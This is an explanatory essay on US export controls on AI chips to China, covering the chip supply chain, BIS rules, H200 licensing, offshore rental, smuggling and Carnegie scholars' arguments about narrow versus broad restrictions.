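# The Carnegie Endowment on US-China technology competition, chips and export controls

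## The authors, the chip supply chain and the US rules

Since 2018 the United States has tightened the limits on what American companies, and many foreign ones, may sell to China's technology industry. It does this mainly through export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, services or know-how abroad or to particular buyers. These controls now focus mainly on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. People who study the policy disagree about how far the controls should go, and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace have written some of the most influential work on the question.

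Carnegie is a Washington think tank founded in 1910 by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie. It takes no institutional positions, and its scholars answer for their own arguments. Jon Bateman, who wrote the 2022 report *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling*, co-directs its technology programme. According to his Carnegie staff profile, *Jon Bateman*, he was previously an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, a director for cyber strategy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and an adviser and speechwriter to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Despite this security background, he argues for narrow restrictions. Matt Sheehan studies China's AI industry and the policies that shape it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins writes about policy he worked on in government. According to AI Frontiers' *Alasdair Phillips-Robins*, he advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on AI, semiconductors and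 export controls from 2023 to 2025. He and Sam Winter-Levy, also at Carnegie, have written about the terms on which the United States should sell AI chips abroad.

### How an advanced chip comes about

Engineers at Nvidia, in California, design AI chips such as the H200, using specialised software to lay out tens of billions of transistors. Nvidia owns no factory that can make the chip, so it sends the design to TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern with light, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and check the result. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells machines that use it. These machines depend on parts, such as light sources, that very few suppliers can make.

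China leads at none of these stages. The table draws largely on the list of market leaders in *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide that Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

| Stage | Leading firms | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
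| Manufacture | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Parts for the equipment | Cymer (light sources) | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

AI depends on such chips because training a large model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, which developers spread over thousands of chips working at once. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. CSIS puts the speed of this memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, more than 130 times that of conventional memory. The chips also have to exchange results continually. A developer who cannot get the best chips can use a larger number of worse ones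 by spending more money and using more electricity. That possibility has caused much of the trouble with the US rules.

### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018.

BIS's simplest tool is to require a licence to export a product. The exporter applies, and BIS decides under a review policy it has already announced. That policy may be a "presumption of denial", which in practice means refusal, or case-by-case review. A rule of 15 January 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) moved the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, that its shipments to China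 will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and that the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment.

The Entity List restricts specific buyers rather than products. It names organisations that may not buy controlled US items without a licence, whatever country the seller is in. BIS added Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, to the list in May 2019.

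Neither tool would have much effect on a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer. BIS uses the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) for such chips, which extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make with US technology. Practically every advanced factory uses American machines or software, so the rule reaches most of the world's production. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, to the Entity List and applied the FDPR to them. Any factory that made chips for them then needed a US licence to deliver, as the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

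### From Huawei to the December 2024 update

Huawei was the first large target. The first Trump administration feared that its good, cheap equipment would become the backbone of 5G telephone networks around the world and give Beijing a lasting advantage, according to the Brookings Institution commentary *Ball game's over* (2026). The 2019 listing cut Huawei off from American suppliers. In 2020 BIS used the FDPR to stop TSMC and other foreign factories from making chips to Huawei's designs.

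Huawei then turned to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. In September 2023 Huawei presented the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. US rules had aimed to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres; a lower number means finer circuits. SMIC had no extreme ultraviolet machines. CSIS explains that SMIC used older lithography equipment and split each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, as TSMC had once done.

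By then the policy covered far more than one company. The Biden administration had issued controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China as a whole, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates to 7 October 2022. The 2022 limits applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia promptly designed the A800 and H800 to comply. Their interconnect speeds were 400 gigabytes per second or less, below the limit of 600, and the chips remained highly useful for AI.

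The October 2023 update dealt with this by dropping the interconnect test. It lowered the processing score at which a chip could be controlled from 4,800 to 1,600, and added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to catch small but efficient chips. It also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries, because Chinese firms could buy through subsidiaries and partners abroad. Raimondo later warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip to avoid the new limits, she would control it "the very next day".

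In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued new controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, including *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The measures stopped sales to China of high-bandwidth memory from the HBM2E generation upwards, which Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered and which Huawei was buying from Samsung. They also applied the FDPR to chipmaking equipment. Until then, an American toolmaker could supply a Chinese factory from a plant outside the United States, provided that no American took part. BIS also added another 140 companies to the Entity List. A new compliance warning required exporters to check for links between restricted and unrestricted factories. It arose because SMIC had joined two such factories with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them, so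 that they worked as one plant.

### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

The Biden administration's last measure, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, never took full effect, and the second Trump administration withdrew it in May. Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had built to comply with the rules. Brookings estimates that the H20 had earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024. The department reversed its decision in July, but Chinese authorities, citing security, then told companies not to buy the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is much stronger than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

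Washington then approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. As of mid-May 2026 they had bought nothing, because Beijing would not let them. Brookings gives several reasons. Chinese officials had learned from the H20 episode that Washington might cut off any chip their companies came to rely on. They also wanted to protect the market for domestic chips, much as they had kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while a Chinese network, UnionPay, grew. Consistent with that explanation, officials then began to admit H200s in small lots for training models, while pressing companies to run finished models on Chinese processors.

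In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chip had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that each buyer's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

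The firmest figure comes from Nvidia's accounts, which show that it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had since stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter.

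Kress gave a value of $2.4 billion but not the number of chips. The prices in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, allow a rough estimate. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China in October, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to more than $35,000 a chip, including the server, so $2.4 billion would buy about 65,000 chips. The story also cites two unnamed people as saying that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If that figure is right, Nvidia's $2.4 billion cannot include most of them, because that would come to only $4,000 a chip. The number of chips in use on the mainland is probably still in the tens of thousands.

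Chinese demand continues. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million units of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that complies with the US rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

### Offshore data centres and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies have also used Nvidia's chips without importing them. A company headquartered in China needed a licence to buy restricted chips anywhere in the world, but a Malaysian or Singaporean operator could buy them without one and legally rent out the computing power to Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that Malaysia had drawn more than $34 billion of data-centre investment, mostly from American and Chinese companies (cited by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). ByteDance reportedly provided nearly 70 per cent of the business of one operator, DayOne.

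BIS moved against this arrangement in the same month. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), names the Treasury and the National Security Council as the rule's authors, which is unusual for an export control. The rule took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out its terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the end user is headquartered in the United States. They also need one for any country if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

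The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points on BIS's processing score, in one data centre or across several linked ones. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than the 10,000 that ByteDance received in China. The rule also covers operators that find Chinese customers only after importing their chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

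Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours tight controls, welcomed the rule as closing a major loophole. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), he describes it as a ban on renting large quantities of chips to China. The rule is actually a licence requirement, so how much it restricts will depend on how many applications BIS grants.

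### Smuggled chips and the Senate hearing

Unlike offshore rental, smuggling is illegal, and its scale is much harder to establish. By 2024 reporters had found single orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers, according to CSIS. The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Journal saw records of the company arranging to send nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips to companies in China, but the records do not show what arrived. The sum is about five times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the autumn quarter. In June Brookings had judged the reported evasion of the controls marginal, but that judgement was wrong if even half of the Megaspeed chips reached China.

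McGuire, drawing on the New York Times, describes how few obstacles Megaspeed faced in buying chips. The company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean entity took ownership of it and three weeks after BIS barred sales to Chinese-headquartered firms worldwide. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on chips, which suppliers could ship without a licence because the company was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it.

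On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. He acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with the controls and found no proof against Megaspeed. The Justice Department is also investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senators pressed Huang on how many chips Megaspeed had received, and by McGuire's account he gave no clear answer.

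Senators from both parties expressed anger at the hearing. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). McGuire expects Congress to pass three export-control measures before the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, the older type of equipment SMIC used to make its 7-nanometre chips.

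## Jon Bateman's case for narrow restrictions

Jon Bateman published his report on 25 April 2022, about six months before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China as a whole. American officials had already spent several years cutting Chinese companies off from American technology, and he wanted to know where they meant to stop. In an earlier essay, "On Decoupling", Bateman (2020) set out questions that Washington had not settled, such as how to work with allies when some of them would not break with China. The only answer he called clearly wrong was "lurching forward without a coherent strategy or even real debate".

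### Wide powers and no stopping point

Federal officials can restrict almost any technology trade with China by invoking "national security" or "the public interest", terms that give them wide discretion. Bateman (2022) writes in *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* that, as of early 2022, they had used only a small fraction of most of these powers.

The Commerce Department shares these powers with several other agencies. The Treasury secretary chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which can block foreign purchases of American companies, and the Federal Communications Commission licenses telecoms carriers. These bodies work under different laws and often decide in secret, and nobody had written a strategy to guide them all. SenseTime, an AI company, and Hytera, which makes two-way radios, were among the Chinese firms that Washington had restricted most,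 yet no restriction applied to both.

Even so, the number of China-based names on the Entity List rose from 130 to 532 between 2018 and 2022, and China's share of the list rose from 14 to 29 per cent. Chinese buyers also sought fewer American companies. In a summary published alongside the report, *Key Takeaways From “U.S.-China Technological ‘Decoupling’”* (2022), Bateman says that their filings with CFIUS fell by 71 per cent between 2018 and 2021, while filings from other countries held steady. The full report counts 60 Chinese filings in 2017 and 17 in 2020, nearly the same fall over different years. Tougher screening was probably only part of the cause, since Chinese direct investment in the United States was falling overall.

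US officials had hardly used other tools against China. Only 3 per cent of the targets on the Treasury's harshest sanctions list were based there, and the Treasury had sanctioned most of those for dealings with countries such as Iran and North Korea. Officials therefore had plenty of room to go further, and Bateman thought they were more likely to do too much than too little.

### Three camps

Bateman sorts the American debate into restrictionists, cooperationists and centrists, and admits that the sorting is crude.

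Restrictionists believe that technology ties favour Beijing, because China uses them to gain lasting military and industrial strength while Americans get cheaper goods. If that is right, each further year of open trade helps a rival, and Washington is running out of time to prevent Chinese dominance. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, wanted to expand the limits on American investment in China "by at least an order of magnitude". Senator Tom Cotton proposed sanctions that would amount to a "death sentence" for China's leading firms. Atkinson (2021) made a more modest version of the argument in *What Can Be Done to Slow Down China’s Technological Advancement?*, writing that slowing China down gives companies in the United States and allied countries time to invest in the next generation of technology and so keep their lead.

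Cooperationists believe that trade with China helps keep America ahead. Chip companies spend part of what they earn in China on research, so a ban on sales can weaken the firms it was meant to protect. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned that broad restrictions put the country's leadership at risk. Many cooperationists also doubt that governments can control knowledge and supply chains that already cross many borders. Some progressives favor cooperation for other reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that a confrontation would feed militarism and bigotry at home, and more than forty activist groups wanted the two countries to work together on clean energy.

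Centrists accept that China is a serious long-term challenge but think that some of the threats are exaggerated. They favour a "small yard" of sensitive technologies behind a "high fence", a phrase from Robert Gates, a former defence secretary. They want allies to adopt the same restrictions, because a Chinese buyer can often find another supplier. Above all they want public investment, since Washington has far more influence over American technology than over China's. They worry most that the American government may not be able to strike the right balance. Bateman shares this worry, and it is a real difficulty for his strategy, which relies on agencies to make fine distinctions that, by his own account, they often make badly.

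### Using restrictions to buy time

Bateman sides with the centrists mainly because the future is uncertain. Nobody in 2022 could say what China would want in twenty years, how AI would change the economy, or which side other countries would take. He concludes that Washington should choose policies that would make sense in several different futures.

Investment in research, education and supply chains meets that standard. It will lower the economic cost if the United States later has to cut its technology ties with China, and help American firms compete if trade continues. But such investment takes many years to produce results. Restrictions work quickly, and the president can often impose them without Congress, so Bateman would use them to hold China back in a few areas until the investment produces results.

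Bateman would use restrictions sparingly because they do damage at home. American firms lose sales and skilled workers, and European and Asian competitors may take the business. He thinks a restriction is justified only where China is close to an advantage that is unique, strategically significant and long-lasting. The United States could lose first place in some industries and still thrive, but not if China became so dominant that American companies were shut out of important markets.

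5G network equipment passed this test. Until 2019 Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE seemed likely to dominate the world market, and because countries keep this equipment for many years, their lead would have lasted. Washington restricted both companies, pressed other governments to buy elsewhere and paid small American carriers to replace Chinese equipment. Bateman judged the campaign reasonably successful. Several major countries chose other suppliers, and engineers gained time to develop O-RAN, an open design for 5G networks that created opportunities for American firms.

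### The danger of a spiral

Bateman's other reason for restraint is that Washington may lose control of the effects of its restrictions, because companies, universities and foreign governments try to guess the next one and act before it comes. In one of his examples, the Justice Department announced charges in July 2020 against six Chinese researchers for hiding ties to the Chinese military, and more than a thousand others reportedly left the country. An unnamed official told the Washington Post that nobody had expected so many to go. Prosecutors later dropped five of the six cases, yet the department described the departures as a success for deterrence.

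Vague rules make such reactions worse. In 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students with links to Beijing's "military-civil fusion" programme, which draws companies and universities into military work, but the government never said publicly which links counted. Researchers at Georgetown University guessed that the ban would exclude 3,000 to 5,000 students a year and warned that a broader reading would exclude many more. Bateman expected some students not to apply and some universities to turn away applicants whom the government would have let in.

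Beijing can also retaliate. As of 2022, it had mostly done so by copying American measures. For example, it created an "unreliable entities list" after Washington made more use of the Entity List. Bateman pointed out that China could do much more harm, above all by restricting the rare earth metals used in many technologies, which it nearly monopolises.

He also feared that presidents would find restrictions on China easier to impose than to lift, because lifting one makes them look weak. Companies that depend on Chinese trade may go out of business and stop lobbying for it, while security contractors profit from confrontation and lobby for more. President Biden did keep Trump's tariffs and the special rule against Huawei. But the second Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule and opened sales of the H200 to China, so a president who wants to loosen the controls can. Bateman was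 more accurate about China. Beijing kept its companies from buying chips that Washington had approved, partly because Chinese officials no longer trusted the supply.

Bateman proposes that Washington say publicly what it is trying to achieve and where the restrictions will end. This would reassure other countries only if they believed it, and he concedes that American leaders struggle to make promises that outlast an administration. The Commerce Department's quick reversal over the H20 chip in 2025 gave other countries even less reason to trust such promises.

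### Nine objectives

Officials often speak of countering "Chinese tech threats" as if these were all one problem. Bateman separates nine objectives:

- keeping a military edge over China
- limiting espionage against national security
- preventing sabotage in a crisis
- limiting Chinese influence operations
- denying support for repression by China or with its help
- countering unfair economic practices and the theft of intellectual property
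- competing and leading in strategic industries
- gaining general leverage over China
- shaping political narratives at home

He calls the last two ancillary because the technology itself is not the concern. Bateman thinks Trump wasted the leverage his tariffs gave him and "botched" the talks that followed by accepting better market access instead of holding out for deeper reforms.

The objectives can also conflict. Keeping out Chinese graduate students makes it harder for China to acquire American know-how, but it also deprives American laboratories of some of their best workers. Bateman therefore wants agencies to consider each objective separately and set a standard for it before weighing the side effects on everything else.

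His procedure for the military edge is the most detailed. The Pentagon would begin with the wars it already plans for, such as the defence of Taiwan, and ask which new Chinese capabilities would do most to make the American mission fail. It can answer fairly concretely for the next five or ten years. Beyond that the answers become speculative, and a proposed restriction would have to meet a higher standard. Intelligence analysts would then judge whether China's military could obtain the technology and use it well, and how far it depended on foreigners to do so. Regulators would assess whether a restriction could work. Finally, the National Security Council would lead a review of the restriction's economic and diplomatic drawbacks.

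### Drone swarms, smartphones and chips

Drone swarms easily pass the first step of this procedure. Many military analysts fear that China could overwhelm an aircraft carrier with large numbers of cheap, self-coordinating drones, which could decide a battle. Designing a restriction would be much harder, because China's drone industry is already the best in the world and makes most of what it needs. When the Trump administration put DJI, the world's largest dronemaker, on the Entity List in 2020, a former DJI official predicted that the company would replace its few American parts without severe harm.

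Swarming itself was still in development, and Bateman thought it might offer better targets for restrictions. The drones need precise short-range communication equipment, which Washington could perhaps control if China did not already lead in it. The software is a poor target because companies in many countries are working on it and researchers publish much of the science openly. He therefore lists swarms among the technologies that may need tighter restrictions, but the case for restricting them depends on finding a part that China cannot make or buy elsewhere.

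Bateman thinks that further restrictions on smartphones, geolocation data and social media platforms would probably do more harm than good. China competes strongly in smartphones but does not dominate the market, so the industry does not meet his economic test for restrictions. The military case also seems weak, judging by Xiaomi, a large Chinese maker of phones and other electronics. In January 2021 the Pentagon named it a "Communist Chinese Military Company", which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's evidence was that Xiaomi planned to invest in 5G and AI, as most global technology companies did, and that a Chinese ministry had once given it public recognition. A federal judge blocked the designation after the Pentagon failed to identify any technology that Xiaomi had passed to the Chinese state.

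Bateman argues that governments are poor at predicting which inventions will matter. He cites a 1995 White House list of critical technologies that included virtual-reality software but left out personal mobile devices. He opposes government restrictions on categories as broad as "AI" or "the Internet of Things".

Semiconductors are among the few technologies where Bateman thinks American controls are "clearly desirable". He notes that experts broadly supported the existing controls while arguing over the details. But he warns that American restrictions could be futile without help from the other countries that supply equipment for making 5- and 7-nanometre chips.

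He was also uneasy about how the controls had spread. The US government had long tried to keep powerful supercomputers from the Chinese military, which could use them to design nuclear weapons and missiles. Since 2015 it had extended the Entity List from military bodies to nearly every important Chinese organisation in the field, including chip designers. Many of these organisations also forecast the weather or support medical research. Without announcing it, the United States had moved from opposing China's military use of supercomputers to opposing Chinese supercomputing in general. Bateman asked the Biden administration to review its chip restrictions in light of this shift.

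Chips do not fit Bateman's general test well, because in 2022 China was years behind in advanced chips and nowhere near a unique and lasting advantage. The argument for restricting them has to rest on what the Chinese military might do with them, and therefore on how soon AI will matter in war.

### Eric Schmidt's disagreement

Eric Schmidt, who wrote the foreword to Bateman's report, praised it warmly but rejected its view that AI would probably not transform warfare for a long time. "I'll take the other side of that bet," he wrote. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence.

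Bateman argued that a war over Taiwan in the next few years would depend on familiar factors such as China's skill at landing troops, Taiwan's will to fight and the position of American forces. China's most promising military uses of AI so far were in back-office work, such as predicting when equipment would need maintenance. He could even cite Schmidt's commission, which had placed the danger of AI deciding a battle "in the coming decades".

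A restriction that delays China by three years and weakens American research does more harm than good if the contest lasts for decades, but the delay might be worth almost any sacrifice if AI could decide a war within ten years. Bateman was writing seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since improved so quickly that his timetable now looks too slow. The timetable is probably the weakest part of his report, and correcting it makes the case for restricting AI chips stronger than he allowed.

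Bateman discloses that Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture Schmidt co-founded, gave a grant for the report's editing and distribution, and that the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation supported its research and writing. The report also describes the work of a group Schmidt had helped to lead as a "leading centrist statement". The grant does not seem to have led Bateman to agree with Schmidt about AI.

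### Had the restrictionists won?

Bateman responded to the October 2022 controls in a Foreign Policy magazine article titled "Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China". He wrote that restrictionists "have won the strategy debate inside the Biden administration" and that centrists had lost. The Geopolitical Economy Report's *US waging ‘unilateral’ economic and tech war to halt China’s rise*, an article fiercely hostile to American policy, quotes him at length. Bateman objected that the damage to China would be mainly economic and far out of proportion to the military concerns Washington cited. He also complained that officials had consulted allies and companies too little. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that he expected the controls to make it much harder and more expensive for China to catch up.

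Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already given the best reply. For years the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. Sullivan said that this was no longer enough for technologies on which so many others depend, and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in a legal article on JD Supra). On this reasoning, Bateman's test would lead the United States to act too late. Washington can deny China a technology only while China still needs to buy it, and by the time Chinese firms are close to dominance they will have suppliers of their own. Bateman's drone example supports this, since American restrictions could do little to a company that hardly needed American parts. His point about keeping options open also supports acting early, because Washington can lose the option to restrict by waiting.

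Bateman's argument that the restrictions were disproportionate is also weaker for chips than for most goods. He himself had described how Beijing presses private companies to help its armed forces and how hard exporters find it to tell civilian buyers from military ones. A narrower rule aimed only at military buyers would have been easy to evade.

His argument about allies was stronger. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who defended the controls in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, pointed out a gap in the equipment rules. Americans could no longer service advanced machines in Chinese factories without a licence, but Japanese and Dutch engineers at non-American companies still could. The administration needed help from Japan and the Netherlands to make the policy work, according to *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*.

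Restrictionists did not think they had won. In April 2024 Pottinger and Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman, accused Biden of seeking a short-term thaw with Beijing instead of victory, as the South China Morning Post's *US policy on China must pivot to cold-war stance from managing competition* reported. They nonetheless credited him with restricting China's access to critical technologies in their essay, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) republished. In a milder assessment for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), two of Bateman's colleagues, Chivvis and Hsia, describe an administration that set out to combine vigorous competition, including in technology, with restraint.

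Bateman's claim was therefore too broad for Biden's China policy as a whole, but it fairly described Biden's policy on chips. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, similarly argued that Biden was calling two contradictory policies "competition", one that kept the US and Chinese economies connected and another that shut China out of the industries that mattered most for the future.

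## Matt Sheehan on the October 2022 controls, and what has happened since

Bateman thought the October 2022 controls went too far, while his colleague Matt Sheehan was more interested in whether they would work. About three weeks after the rules came out, Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, explained what was new in them and forecast their effects over three periods. Much of what he expected can now be checked, because the first period ended in October 2025 and the second began in October 2026.

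### Four layers of restriction

Sheehan describes a policy that had moved back along the supply chain over four years, from chips to the machines that make them and then to the parts inside those machines.

Washington had previously cut off specific companies, chiefly Huawei. The new rules required a licence to sell advanced chips to anyone in China, with a presumption of denial. New versions of the FDPR extended the restrictions to foreign factories. China's military had kept buying American-designed AI chips through shell companies despite earlier bans on sales to the military, which strengthened the argument for covering the whole country.

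**Chipmaking equipment.** In 2018 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to withhold ASML's most advanced machines from China. The October 2022 controls also barred sales to China of American-made equipment for producing advanced chips, but did not apply the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to foreign firms' equipment.

The controls on components for chipmaking tools were new. Chinese toolmakers depend on precision lasers, mirrors and other parts that sometimes come from a single American or allied firm. Cutting off these parts hurt the companies that might otherwise have replaced the American toolmakers.

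The October 2022 controls required American citizens, permanent residents, anyone living in the United States and American companies to get a licence before helping China produce advanced chips. Toolmakers stopped servicing Chinese factories' machines, some of which need maintenance every couple of days. China also lost experienced engineers, whose skills take decades to build and are hard to put in a manual.

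### Capabilities versus leverage

Before October 2022, officials and analysts argued over whether to weaken China's technology immediately or keep it dependent on American suppliers. Sheehan explains the choice by describing how chip companies learn from one another. A factory improves by making chips for demanding designers, and a toolmaker improves by selling to good factories that report what goes wrong.

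Chinese companies mostly did not learn from one another in this way, because they could buy something better abroad. The best Chinese chip designers had their chips made in Taiwan, so Chinese factories lost their most useful customers. Those factories bought foreign machines, so Chinese toolmakers struggled to get started. Selling to China therefore gave it better technology in the short run but kept its own industry weak, and Washington could still threaten to stop the sales later.

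A ban on chips and machines alone would have pushed Chinese firms to work together. The Biden administration bet that losing foreign components and expertise would hurt these firms more than this cooperation could help them. Sheehan had earlier warned against such a strategy. In his essay he still called that worry legitimate, but he thought the long-run outcome was too uncertain to say the administration was wrong.

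### How the White House decided

Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden officials for a March 2026 study published by the Carnegie Endowment. They found that the administration had been arguing over the same trade-off for more than a year.

The technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC) pushed for the controls. Several of them came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where researchers had worked on such proposals since the first Trump administration. They believed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so an early restriction would have a much larger effect later. Chris McGuire, a member of that staff, helped find where China depended on foreign suppliers. A plan was ready by late 2021.

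The Treasury resisted it. Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Their officials expected China to catch up anyway and thought Washington would have more bargaining power if Chinese AI ran on American hardware. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward their view. The NSC staff replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American suppliers, so the dependence would not last, and that in the meantime China's military and hackers would get better AI.

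Chipmakers lobbied so hard that one NSC official called their effort a "scorched-earth campaign". Biden eventually sided with the NSC, but the argument had delayed the rules by most of a year, during which Chinese companies stockpiled chips and equipment. China's furious reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 settled the timing, and another official said it "enabled us to pull the trigger".

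Chivvis and Hsia credit the administration with a coherent strategy, but they judge that restrictions could only gain time and would not strengthen the American economy. Their evidence is better on how officials reached the decision than on what it achieved. All the interviewees had served under Biden, and Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge that some may have exaggerated their achievements.

### The first three years

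Sheehan expected that for one to three years the controls would have a "truly devastating" impact on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. He thought Chinese industry would probably have to go back to older chips as its stockpiles ran down.

Within eleven months of the October 2022 controls, Huawei was selling the Mate 60 Pro, which has a 7-nanometre processor. Chinese AI companies also kept buying the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for them, and legally imported about a million in 2024, according to the historian Chris Miller in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

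Sheehan was closer to the truth about manufacturing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The research group Epoch AI puts the figure at 800,000, against 4.5 million for Nvidia, but much of Huawei's supply came from foreign factories. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC illicitly made Huawei nearly three million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used two dies. Chinese firms also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before Washington restricted it in December 2024. The October 2022 rules did not cover that memory, so the first three years were a weak test of what complete controls could do.

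The October 2022 rules are also only part of the reason Chinese factories have been held back. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine from a Dutch company in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale. Miller thinks SMIC would then have bought many more and become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. If he is right, much of the effect came from that earlier decision.

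The chip restrictions were meant to hold back Chinese AI, but Miller concluded in July 2025 that they had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes the success of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to better memory management and the use of synthetic data.

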